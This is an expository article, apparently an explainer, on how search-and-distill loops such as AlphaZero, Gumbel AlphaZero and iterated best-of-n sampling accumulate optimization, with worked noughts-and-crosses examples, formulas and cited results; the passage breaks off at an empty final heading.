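# Search-and-distill training loops and how much optimization they accumulate

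## How search and training feed each other

A search-and-distill loop trains a program to make decisions. At each decision, the program runs a limited search through possible futures. A neural network then learns to reproduce what the search found, a step researchers call distillation, and the improved network guides the next search. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

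*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the pairing of search with an evaluation function, which scores positions, to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same pairing, but people had designed its evaluation function by hand, and its searches did not improve it. In a search-and-distill loop, the evaluation function keeps learning from the searches it guides.

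Each search is small. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. Each simulation follows one path down a tree of possible continuations, so 800 are far too few to exhaust a chess position. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess this way while its network went through 700,000 training steps. Can a search that looks only a little way ahead still produce near-optimal behaviour if training puts its results into a network thousands of times? Each round starts from the previous round's improvements, so small gains might accumulate until no further improvement is possible. The gains might also stop early, or errors might accumulate alongside them. This is primarily a question about algorithms, but it also matters for AI alignment, where several arguments concern agents that maximize an objective.

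### Values in a small position

Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from rewards, has a standard vocabulary for such problems, which noughts and crosses can illustrate. In the position below, it is X's turn, and the letters mark the empty squares.

```
O | O | X
X | O | a
b | X | c
```

Each position is a state, and each legal move is an action. The reward comes at the end of the game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A policy's value function gives the expected total reward from a state when play follows that policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. In board games γ is 1, because a win on move sixty is worth as much as a win on move ten.

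Suppose both players move at random. If X takes *c*, X wins whatever follows, because *c* blocks O's diagonal and threatens to complete two lines at once. If X takes *a* or *b*, O has an even chance of taking *c* and winning; otherwise X takes *c* and wins. Those two moves are therefore each worth 0 on average, and the position is worth 1/3 to X. The value of a state always depends on the policy the players follow. With perfect play on both sides, *c* is still worth +1, but *a* and *b* are each worth −1, and the position is worth +1 because X will choose *c*.

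Perfect play satisfies an equation that defines each value through the values one move later. In the form that Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, use for two-player games, it reads

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) - \gamma V^*(f(s,a)) \right],$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the position after move $a$ and $R$ is any reward that the move brings. The minus sign is there because the next position belongs to the opponent. In noughts and crosses a computer can work backwards from finished games and fill in every value. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, so a neural network has to estimate values, and move probabilities too, for positions that nobody has listed.

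The small position also shows how an accurate position value can make up for a short search. None of X's moves ends the game, so a one-move search that uses only the rules can't show which move is best. Finding the forced win that way takes a three-move search. If the search already has a correct value for the position after *c*, one move of lookahead is enough.

### Expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) named the general scheme expert iteration. Expert iteration pairs a slow tree search, called the expert, with a fast neural network, called the apprentice.

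1. Start with some initial apprentice, and build an expert by letting that apprentice guide a tree search.
2. Let the apprentice play against itself, and collect a set of states from those games.
3. Run the expert on each collected state and store its recommendation as a training target.
4. Train a new apprentice to predict the targets.
5. Rebuild the expert around the new apprentice, and go back to step 2.

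Step 5 rebuilds the expert, which changes what the network learns to copy. Without that step, this would be ordinary imitation learning, in which a network copies an existing expert and has no reason to end up much better than it.

Search and the network make up for each other's weaknesses. A tree search finds strong continuations from one position but learns nothing about any other. A network can apply a pattern to millions of positions, but without search it has to find good moves by trial and error. Anthony and his co-authors identify two quantities that set the speed of learning. The first is how much better the expert (the search) plays than the apprentice (the network) that guides it, which limits how much a round can gain. The second is how closely the new apprentice matches the expert, which determines how much of that gain is kept. A loop can therefore stall either because the search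 finds nothing better than the network's own choice or because the network cannot learn the improvements the search finds.

The form of the target also matters. The network can be trained to predict the single move that the search selected or, as Anthony and colleagues proposed, the share of simulations that went to each move, called its visit share. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so the network is penalized less for confusing them than for missing a move that is clearly best. In their tests on the board game Hex, networks trained on the two kinds of target predicted the search's moves about equally well, but visit shares produced a player some 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Visit shares are also useful inside the loop because the next search needs an estimate of how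 promising each legal move is, including moves that the current expert would never play.

### One round of AlphaZero

DeepMind independently arrived at the same algorithm with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its search in full, and AlphaZero kept nearly all of it. A single network with weights $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The vector $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, which the search uses as a prior to guide where it looks first. The number $v$ estimates the final result for the player to move.

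The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of futures one simulation at a time. For every move $a$ in every position $s$ of the tree it stores a visit count $N(s,a)$, a mean value $Q(s,a)$ and the prior probability $P(s,a)$. A simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under a rule named PUCT:

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

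The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high prior and shrinks as a move is visited more. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search relies mostly on the prior at first and more on the measured values later.

When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Older Go programs played a quick game to the end at this point, but AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use only the network's value $v$, or the actual result if the game is over. The search passes this value back up the path, adding one visit to each move and setting its $Q$ to the mean of all the values returned through it, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because its errors partly cancel over a large subtree.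 Classical chess search instead takes the maximum or minimum at each level, which carries the largest errors to the top.

The earlier noughts-and-crosses position can illustrate the rule. An untrained network gives the moves *a*, *b* and *c* priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, returns $v = 0$ for every unfinished position and treats all later moves as equally likely. The constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. Ties go to the move with the larger prior or, if the priors are also equal, to square *c*.

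| Move | Prior | Visits after 8 simulations | Visits after 16 simulations | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| *b* | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 0.125 |
| *c* | 0.20 | 4 | 12 | 0.75 |

The first simulation tries *a* and the second tries *b*. The third tries *a* again, finds O's winning reply and returns −1. The fourth tries *c*. The fifth finds the refutation of *b*, and every later simulation tries *c*, although the search doesn't find the forced win until the eighth. After sixteen simulations, the search picks the winning move, even though the network alone favoured a losing one.

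After the last simulation, AlphaZero converts visit counts into probabilities $\pi_a \propto N(s,a)^{1/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most-visited move. AlphaGo Zero kept $\tau$ at 1 for the first 30 moves of a training game, for variety, and then lowered it almost to zero. It also mixed random noise into the prior at the root of the search tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search could try any legal move. The program chooses a move according to $\pi$, searches again from the new position, and repeats this until the game ends with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1.

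Each position from the game now becomes a training example $(s, \boldsymbol{\pi}, z)$, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The middle term, a cross-entropy, pulls the move probabilities towards the search's visit shares. The last term keeps the weights small. For the position above, the cross-entropy starts at about 1.44 and can fall no lower than 0.74, which it reaches when $\mathbf{p}$ equals the visit shares. If X wins, the value error starts at 1. AlphaGo Zero used a new network to generate games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used its latest weights.

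The visit shares come from the search. The value target, *z*, comes from a game played to its end, so it contains no estimate by the network. Many other systems learn values by bootstrapping, which means training an estimate on a target that includes a later estimate. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes the loop for single-agent tasks, where a discounted sum of later rewards replaces *z* and the rest stays the same.

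Silver's team interprets the procedure as a version of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between estimating the value of a policy and using those estimates to improve it. The textbook improvement step looks one move ahead, while a tree search looks several moves ahead, so *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) describes expert iteration as approximate policy iteration with a multi-step improvement. It is approximate because a network never fits its targets exactly and sees only a small fraction of all positions.

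### What one round hands to the next

AlphaZero keeps part of its search tree from one move to the next but discards the tree when the game ends. Search results carry over to later rounds only through the network's weights. The network then guides new searches with its prior over moves and its value estimates.

The prior reduces the number of moves a search has to try. If training fits the visit shares from the table exactly and changes no other output, *c* now has a prior of 0.75. A second search of the same position then starts with *c* and reaches the forced win on its fourth simulation, while the first search needed eight. The search can use the saved simulations to look further ahead.

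Learning the value reduces how far a search must look to find the win. In a search that starts one move before the diagram, with O to play, the old network returned 0 for the diagram position, so the search had to look three moves further to find the win. A network that has learned the value returns something near +1 for X as soon as the search reaches that position. The search is no deeper, but the value at its edge now summarizes play beyond it. Another round of search and training can move this information back one more move.

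Both channels carry mistakes just as easily. With a budget of three simulations, the search in the table would have visited *a* twice, *b* once and *c* never. The policy target for *c*, the winning move, would be zero, and training would push its probability down from 0.2. If the network's priors reached the visit fractions of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, its next three-simulation search would return the same fractions, and the policy would settle on two losing moves. The value channel can correct this. Once the network has learned from lost games that *a* and *b* lead to −1, the third simulation goes to *c* even with a prior of zero. The noise at the top of the tree also guards against settling on losing moves.

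The value target also has a weakness, because it records the result of a game between two copies of the same player. If X plays *a* and O fails to answer at *c*, X wins, and the training data credit a losing move with +1. Searching for both sides makes such oversights rarer, because the search looks for each side's best reply, but a blind spot that both copies share doesn't show up in the results. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) describes how an error in the policy or the value alters the search targets in future self-play.

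Choosing a search budget therefore involves a trade-off. Small searches produce more games for the same amount of computation, but *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that small searches that mostly repeat the network's initial preferences yield many positions and little new information about which moves are good.

MuZero keeps AlphaZero's loop but replaces the rules of the game with a learned model, so the search runs through learned latent dynamics, according to *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026). The link from planner to policy is less direct in TD-MPC, a family of planning methods for continuous control such as robot movement. The planner in *TD-MPC2* (2023) draws some of its candidate action sequences from a network policy, but that policy learns to maximize an estimated value rather than to copy the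 planner, according to *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025).

### Strength alone, strength with search, and distance from the optimum

People often conflate three questions about these systems: how strong the network is alone, how strong it is with search, and how far each is from perfect behaviour.

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's network in a tournament without search, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, and it rated 3,055 Elo. The full program, with five seconds of search per move, rated 5,185. The distillation gap, meaning the difference between a network alone and the same network with search, was 2,130 points, enough for the searching player to win practically every game. Even without search, the network rated just below the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had defeated the European champion using a search spread over 176 graphics processors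 and rated 3,144. Strength with search depends on the time allowed, so a rating should be reported with its search budget. AlphaGo Zero's training searches took about 0.4 seconds per move, far less than its tournament searches.

None of these ratings measures the optimality gap, the difference between an agent's performance and perfect play. Elo ratings compare players with one another and, as Boige and colleagues point out, provide no absolute reference. A program could be rated 2,000 points above every rival and still lose from positions that a perfect player would win. Kong and colleagues likewise distinguish superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, from perfect play, which selects an optimal move in every legal state, as judged by an exact solver.

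Where a solver exists, the optimality gap can be measured in several ways. Boige and co-authors use the error in the value estimates, the regret of single moves, and results in whole games against a perfect opponent. Regret is the value a move loses compared with the best move. Choosing *a* in the noughts-and-crosses position changes the value from +1 to −1, a regret of 2. These measures can give different results. For example, a value function that is too high by the same amount everywhere has a large error but still ranks every move correctly.

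A small distillation gap means that a search of a given size no longer improves on the network's choices, not that the optimality gap is small. Perfect play would produce that result, but so would the three-simulation search that kept returning the same two losing moves. The distillation gap can also stay wide while the network and search together play perfectly, if the network chooses badly on its own but the search corrects every error.

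## How much one search changes a policy, and how rounds multiply

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the visit shares from AlphaZero's hand-designed search rule approximate the policy that maximizes estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the network's prior. The formula for this policy shows how far one search can shift a policy. Applying the formula repeatedly, each time to its previous output, shows the effect of several rounds.

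### One search as a penalized choice

Let $P(a)$ be the prior probability of action $a$ in the position being searched, and $q(a)$ the value that the search has estimated for it. The search approximates the policy

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_{y}\left[\sum_a y(a)\,q(a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,y)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,y)=\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average value of acting according to $y$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it is zero when $y$ equals the prior, and it grows without limit as $y$ approaches zero for any action that the prior allows. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. With $|A|$ legal actions, $N$ simulations and the exploration constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ from the search rule, it is

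$$\lambda = c_{\text{puct}}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}.$$

For large $N$ the weight falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a search needs about a hundred times as many simulations to make the penalty ten times weaker. The solution is

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the one number above every $q(a)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $\alpha$ moves down towards the highest value, and the best action takes nearly all the probability.

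Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a short derivation of this formula. Apart from a small correction to the visit counts, the PUCT score of an action is $q(a) + \lambda P(a)/\hat\pi(a)$, where $\hat\pi(a)$ is its current visit share. Each simulation visits the action with the highest score and lowers that score, so the scores even out over many simulations. Setting every score equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $\hat\pi(a)$ gives the formula.

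How close the shares come to the formula depends on the simulation budget. If the target stays fixed during the search, Grill and colleagues prove that no share differs from it by more than $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$. With 800 simulations and 35 legal moves, this bound is 0.04. On a full Go board, with 362 possible actions, it is 0.31 with 800 simulations and 0.96 with only 16, which barely constrains the shares.

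In a small example, two actions have values 0.5 and 0.6, the prior gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, which takes about 96 simulations when $c_{\text{puct}} = 1$. The probabilities add up to 1 when $\alpha$ is about 0.6316. The better action then gets 0.01/0.0316, or 0.316, and the worse one gets 0.684. One search more than triples the probability of the better action, but the worse one is still more likely.

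### Repeating the step

Suppose the network learns this result exactly, so that 0.316 becomes the prior for the next search, and the values and penalty weight stay the same. When $\lambda$ equals the difference between the two values, as it does here, each round changes the better action's probability from $p$ to $\sqrt{p}$. That probability rises from 0.10 to 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and 0.87 over the first four rounds, and reaches 0.998 after ten.

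Those first four rounds use 384 simulations in total. Under the same formula, a single search of 384 simulations would raise the better action's probability only to 0.58, and a single search would need about 4,350 simulations to reach 0.87. Spreading the budget over rounds works better because each round is penalized only for moving away from the current prior, which is where the last round ended, while one long search is penalized for its full distance from the original network. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of rounds, since it assumes that distillation is perfect and takes no compute, and it ignores the better value estimates that deeper search usually brings.

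The speed depends heavily on the gap $\Delta$ between the two actions' values. Once the better action has most of the probability, each round multiplies the remaining probability of the worse one by about $\lambda/(\lambda+\Delta)$, which is one half in the example. If the values were 0.59 and 0.60 instead, the first round would raise the better action's probability only from 0.10 to 0.11, and even near the end a round would remove only about a tenth of the worse action's remaining probability. A loop of weak searches should therefore eliminate blunders early and take far longer to settle choices between nearly equal moves.

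The example's least realistic assumption is that $q$ stays fixed, since in a real loop the values change as the policy changes. Whether gains in many connected states still lead to the optimum is a separate mathematical question.

### Searches that are too small

The square-root example used the exact formula, but AlphaZero trains on visit counts. Grill and colleagues give several reasons why the counts do worse when simulations are scarce. If the search finds a strong continuation late, the counts reflect it only after many more visits. Counts are whole numbers, so with five simulations each probability in the policy must be a multiple of one fifth. Because the search rule is deterministic, some actions may get no visits unless the simulation budget is large.

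To test whether this matters, the team replaced the counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero. On the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions, the changed version learned faster and ended with a far higher score at 5 simulations per move. From about 24 simulations upwards, the two versions were close. When the team tested the changes separately at 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. Using it to choose moves or inside the search added little. So at that budget, the visit counts left out some of what the search had found. Frankston and Howard built a different search around the same formula and report networks as good as AlphaZero-style ones in about a third of the training time. But their speed-up comes largely from evaluating positions in big batches, so it is weaker evidence about the quality of the targets.

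The exact solution still needs a value for every action, which a search with fewer simulations than actions can't supply. A round may then make the policy worse, as the three-simulation search did in noughts and crosses. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler example with the same priors, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The actions are worth 0, 0 and 1, so the network acting alone earns 0.2 on average. A two-simulation search that tries the two most probable actions and plays the better one earns 0. AlphaZero's root noise doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since it can also worsen a prior that was already right. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee an improved policy when the simulation budget is small.

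Danihelka and colleagues' algorithm, Gumbel AlphaZero, randomizes the choice of candidates in a controlled way. Its simplest form, with $n$ simulations, works as follows.

1. For each action, draw a random number $g(a)$ from the Gumbel distribution and add it to $\log P(a)$.
2. Keep the $n$ actions with the highest totals.
3. Spend one simulation on each to obtain $q(a)$.
4. Play the kept action with the highest $g(a) + \log P(a) + \sigma(q(a))$, where $\sigma$ is any increasing function.

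The proof that this helps is short. With Gumbel noise, the action with the highest total in step 1 is an exact random draw from the prior, so it is the action the network would have played by itself. Step 2 always keeps this action. Step 4 can replace it only with an action of higher value, because adding an increasing function of $q$ can move another action ahead of it only if that action has a higher $q$. For every draw of the noise, then, the search plays an action at least as good as the network's own choice, so it also does at least as well on average. In the three-action example, two simulations include the good action about 49% of the time. If $\sigma$ gives enough weight to value, the expected result rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

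When more simulations are available, the algorithm allocates them by Sequential Halving. A search with 200 simulations might start with 16 candidates, split 50 simulations evenly among them, drop the worse half, and repeat until one remains.

The training target changes too. The algorithm fills in the value of each unvisited action with an estimate of the network's average value in that position. It then adds $\sigma$ of the completed values to the log-probabilities and rescales, which gives

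$$\pi'(a) \propto P(a)\,e^{\sigma(q(a))}.$$

Suppose the two simulations in the example went to the two worthless actions, so the good action was never tried. AlphaZero's visit shares would give the good action a target of zero. This method instead assigns it the average value of 0.2, which is higher than the values of 0 that the search found for the other two. With $\sigma(q) = 5q$, its target rises from 0.20 to 0.40.

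Danihelka and colleagues compared this method with MuZero's usual search, using MuZero's learned model in both. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with 2. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, ordinary MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and the Gumbel version again learned with 2. A two-simulation search only compares the estimated values of two candidate moves, so its success is strong evidence that tiny changes can accumulate, provided they improve the policy on average. It doesn't show that training with 2 simulations leads to the same final strength as training with 200. The Go ratings also come from matches in which every agent searched with 800 simulations per move, so they don't measure how well the networks play without search. With 400 simulations, the Gumbel version did about as well as ordinary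 MuZero or better on full-size Go and chess.

### Errors that cancel and errors that repeat

The guarantee assumes that the search evaluates actions correctly, but in practice it only has estimates. With the exponential target, where $\sigma(q) = q/\lambda$, each round adds the estimated gap in value between two actions, divided by $\lambda$, to their log odds. The result after many rounds therefore depends on the sum of the estimated gaps, including their errors.

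Suppose the true gap between two actions is 0.1, and each round's estimate of it has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A single round then pushes the policy the wrong way about 37% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the true gaps sum to 10, while the errors partly cancel and typically sum to about 3, so the chance that the total points the wrong way is below one in a thousand. But an error that recurs in every round accumulates just as the true gap does. If the search always overrates the worse action by 0.3, the loop moves steadily towards that action.

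*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the step to the reliability of each estimate. Its update has the same exponential form, but divides each action's estimated advantage by a number that grows with the variance of that estimate. An action visited once therefore moves the policy less than an action with fifty visits and the same average. Gumbel AlphaZero applies a single scale to all actions in a position, based on the visit count of the most-visited one. On 9×9 Go, with five training runs per method, the per-action version finished 108 Elo points above standard Gumbel AlphaZero. The lead grew to 277 points when the team added a network output that predicts the value of each action. The standard version got worse with the same addition, presumably because it gave too much weight to the noisy predictions.

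The team also proved that repeated updates of this kind reach optimal play in finite problems if the errors are unrelated from one round to the next and shrink to zero. A value network trained on its own games meets neither condition by default, and its mistakes in one round are likely to resemble those in the next.

### Best of *n*, *k* times

Optimization accumulates by a cleaner law in best-of-$n$ sampling, the simplest form of search. This method draws $n$ candidates from a policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. It is common with language models, where the candidates are whole answers and a separate reward model scores them.

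Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one draw from the starting policy scores no more than $x$, and assume for now that ties never occur. The best of $n$ independent draws scores no more than $x$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $F(x)^n$. Now train the policy until a single draw reproduces this distribution exactly, and run best-of-$n$ again. The best of $n$ draws from the new policy has the distribution $(F(x)^n)^n = F(x)^{n^2}$. After $k$ rounds it is

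$$F(x)^{n^k}.$$

Running $k$ rounds of best-of-$n$, each followed by perfect distillation, gives the same policy as picking the best of $n^k$ draws from the original policy. With $n = 4$ and $k = 10$, that is the best of 1,048,576 draws, even though each selection compares only four candidates. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) state the same law in *BOND* and use it to train language models.

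The KL divergence expresses this amount of selection as a single number. It now takes the new policy first and averages over what the new policy does, the reverse of the order in the search penalty. The new policy makes an answer with score $x$ more likely than before by a factor of $nF(x)^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the new policy's own answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

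in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. For scale, keeping only the top fraction $f$ of a policy's answers and discarding the rest costs $\log(1/f)$ nats. One round of best-of-4 costs 0.64 nats, about as much as discarding the worse 47% of answers. Ten rounds cost 12.9 nats, as much as keeping only the top one in 386,000.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | KL from the start (nats) | Chance that an answer is in the original top millionth |
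|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.000004 |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 0.000016 |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.001 |
| 8 | best of 65,536 | 10.1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | best of 1,048,576 | 12.9 | 0.65 |
| 11 | best of 4,194,304 | 14.2 | 0.98 |

The last column stays near zero for most of the run and then rises steeply. Someone tracking only those exceptional answers would see almost none for seven rounds, even though each of those rounds added as much optimization as each later one.

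The total divergence after ten rounds is twice the 6.4 nats you get by adding 0.64 for each round. The divergences don't add because each one is averaged over a different policy. The first round's 0.64 is averaged over the policy that round produced, which still gives many mediocre answers, whereas the total is averaged over the final policy, which gives almost none. The first round raised the probability of the final policy's answers by nearly the full factor of 4, or 1.39 nats. Averaged over those answers, every early round contributes close to 1.39 nats, and only the last contributes 0.64.

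### Where the divergence stops growing

Much of the literature leaves out a condition on the formula. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ soon picks the better one almost every time. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing. The formula is accurate when each outcome is so rare that $n$ samples hardly ever include a repeat, which can be true of long texts but not of moves in a board game.

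At a single position, selection soon reaches a limit. If the best move starts with a probability of 0.1, no number of rounds can take the policy more than $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, from where it began. Over a whole game, however, the divergences at successive moves add up. A player who starts by choosing the best move a tenth of the time, and ends by choosing it nearly always at each of 40 turns, has moved about 92 nats. The original player would have produced such a game about once in $10^{40}$ attempts, so selecting among complete games could never have found it. Searching at every turn makes it possible to find, because each of the 40 selections only has to pick out a move that the original player would make a tenth of the time. This works only if the value estimates are accurate enough to identify good moves in the middle of a game.

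### When the assumptions fail

The $n^k$ law assumes a score that stays the same from round to round, exact distillation, and enough samples for rare good answers to turn up. Real training meets these conditions only in part.

Sampling is the easiest to quantify. Suppose each round trains on 10,000 selected answers to one question, each the best of 4. The first round then draws 40,000 answers, and an answer with a starting probability of one in a million has about a 4% chance of appearing among them. If the new policy only copied the frequencies it saw, a missing answer would get probability zero and could never return, so ten rounds could not find anything better than the best of the first 40,000 draws. The law would hold for about seven rounds and then fail. A neural network can escape this limit by generalizing. It may learn what good answers have in common and then produce better ones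 than any in its training data. The gains beyond that point come from this generalization, which the derivation does not guarantee.

Errors in scoring and copying also grow with $n$. Best-of-$n$ weights an answer by roughly the $(n-1)$th power of its rank, meaning the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher. Sessa and colleagues point out that a large $n$ therefore magnifies errors in estimating the rank. A 1% error changes an answer's weight by 3% when $n$ is 4 and by a factor of about 29,000 when $n$ is 1,024. This is one of their reasons for taking many small steps. They tested the idea on news summaries scored by a reward model. Training towards a single round of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 levelled off, sooner for smaller $n$. Repeated rounds of best-of-2 and best-of-4 kept improving throughout the run, and best-of-4 improved faster. The direction of these results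 agrees with the law, but they did not check whether the gains matched $n^k$. They also measured the gains with the reward model's own scores, and the same powers of $n$ apply to that model's errors.

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the starting policy gives every possible answer some probability and $n$ is at least 2, exact rounds of best-of-$n$ converge to a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, according to the judge that ranks the answers. In practice, developers often mix some of the original policy back in after each round to preserve the model's other abilities. The process then converges to a compromise between winning and staying close to the original policy, which limits how much optimization can accumulate. For example, if each round adds one unit to the log-odds of a better answer and the mixing then removes a tenth of the total,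 the total after mixing never exceeds nine units, however many rounds are run.

For a faster method that approximates the same compromise, the team proved a bound that allows for errors. Leaving out constants in the last term, it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_T) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{1+\beta\eta}\right)^{T}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0) \;+\; \frac{2\delta}{\beta} \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T \,\log M}{M}}\right).$$

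Here $\pi^*$ is the ideal compromise, $\pi_T$ is the policy after $T$ rounds, $\beta$ is the strength of the pull towards the original policy, $\eta$ is the step size, $\delta$ is the largest error in the judge's preferences, and $M$ is the number of training samples per round. Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The judge's error sets a minimum error that more rounds can't lower, and a weaker pull towards the original policy raises it. The sampling term rises slightly with $T$, and only more samples per round reduce it. The proof assumes the network can represent every target exactly, so a network that can't would add further error.

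Yang and colleagues also ran three methods for three rounds each on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, a variant of BOND fell from 7.86 to 7.78 and SPPO, a self-play method, fell from 8.03 to 7.91. The team's own method rose from 7.99 to 8.20. These differences are small, and the training did not maximize MT-Bench scores, so those scores could fall even while the training score kept rising.

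## When repeated short lookahead provably reaches the optimum

Improving a policy changes the values that the next search should use. Two classical algorithms, value iteration and policy iteration, handle this, and both reach optimal behaviour if they can keep a separate table entry for every state.

### Value iteration

Value iteration starts from any table of estimates $V$. In each round, it replaces every entry with the best total of an immediate reward and the discounted entry one step later:

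$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma V(f(s,a)) \right].$$

Researchers call this replacement a backup. In a two-player game the plus sign becomes a minus, as in the equation for perfect play.

Suppose the largest error anywhere in the table is $E$. The rewards are exact, so each bracket is wrong by at most $\gamma E$, and taking the maximum can't increase that error. After $k$ rounds the largest error is therefore at most $\gamma^k E$. Mathematicians call a step that always shrinks the error this way a contraction.

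In board games $\gamma$ is 1, so the argument gives no guarantee, but the game's limited length can provide one. Connect Four ends after at most 42 moves. One round of backups over every position gives exact values to positions with one move left, because those values depend only on final results. A second round does the same for positions with two moves left. After at most 42 rounds every value is exact, whatever the table contained at the start, even though no search looked more than one move ahead. This requires each round to cover every position. Self-play with a network doesn't cover them all, so Boige and colleagues had to measure how close the network's values come to perfect ones.

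### Policy iteration with a deeper search

Policy iteration, the method that AlphaZero's loop approximates, computes the current policy's exact value in every state and then improves the policy by looking one step ahead. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed what happens when the improvement step looks $h$ steps ahead instead. When actions have certain outcomes, the planner in each state looks for the sequence of $h$ actions with the highest total

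$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{h-1} + \gamma^h V(s_h),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $s_h$ is the state at the end. The new policy takes only the first action of that sequence and plans again from the next state.

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma^h$. Following the best $h$-step plan once and then returning to the old policy is worth as much as applying $h$ backups to the old policy's exact value, and $h$ backups multiply the largest error by at most $\gamma^h$. The new policy does at least this well because it plans again at every step instead of returning to the old policy, so its value lies between the backed-up value and the optimum. The same reasoning shows that the policy never gets worse in any state and stops improving only when it is optimal.

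With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $h = 5$, each round multiplies the error by at most 0.951, so at most 0.66% of the initial error remains after 100 rounds. A single exact lookahead of 500 steps from the starting values would reduce the error by the same factor as those 100 rounds. But with four actions per state, a 500-step search must compare about $10^{301}$ action sequences, while a five-step search compares 1,024. For a problem with a million states, 100 rounds of five-step searches from every state require comparing about $10^{11}$ sequences, which is feasible.

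The saving comes from storing a value for each state. A tree search follows each sequence separately, even when many pass through the same state, whereas a table holds one value for that state that every later search can use. In a search-and-distill loop, the value network replaces the table, so the mathematics supports the basic idea that short searches can add up to a very long one. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how well the network replaces the table.

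According to *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (2022), searching $h$ steps ahead lowers the bound on the number of rounds by a factor of $h$, but the time to compute an $h$-step improvement may grow exponentially with $h$.

### Moving only part of the way

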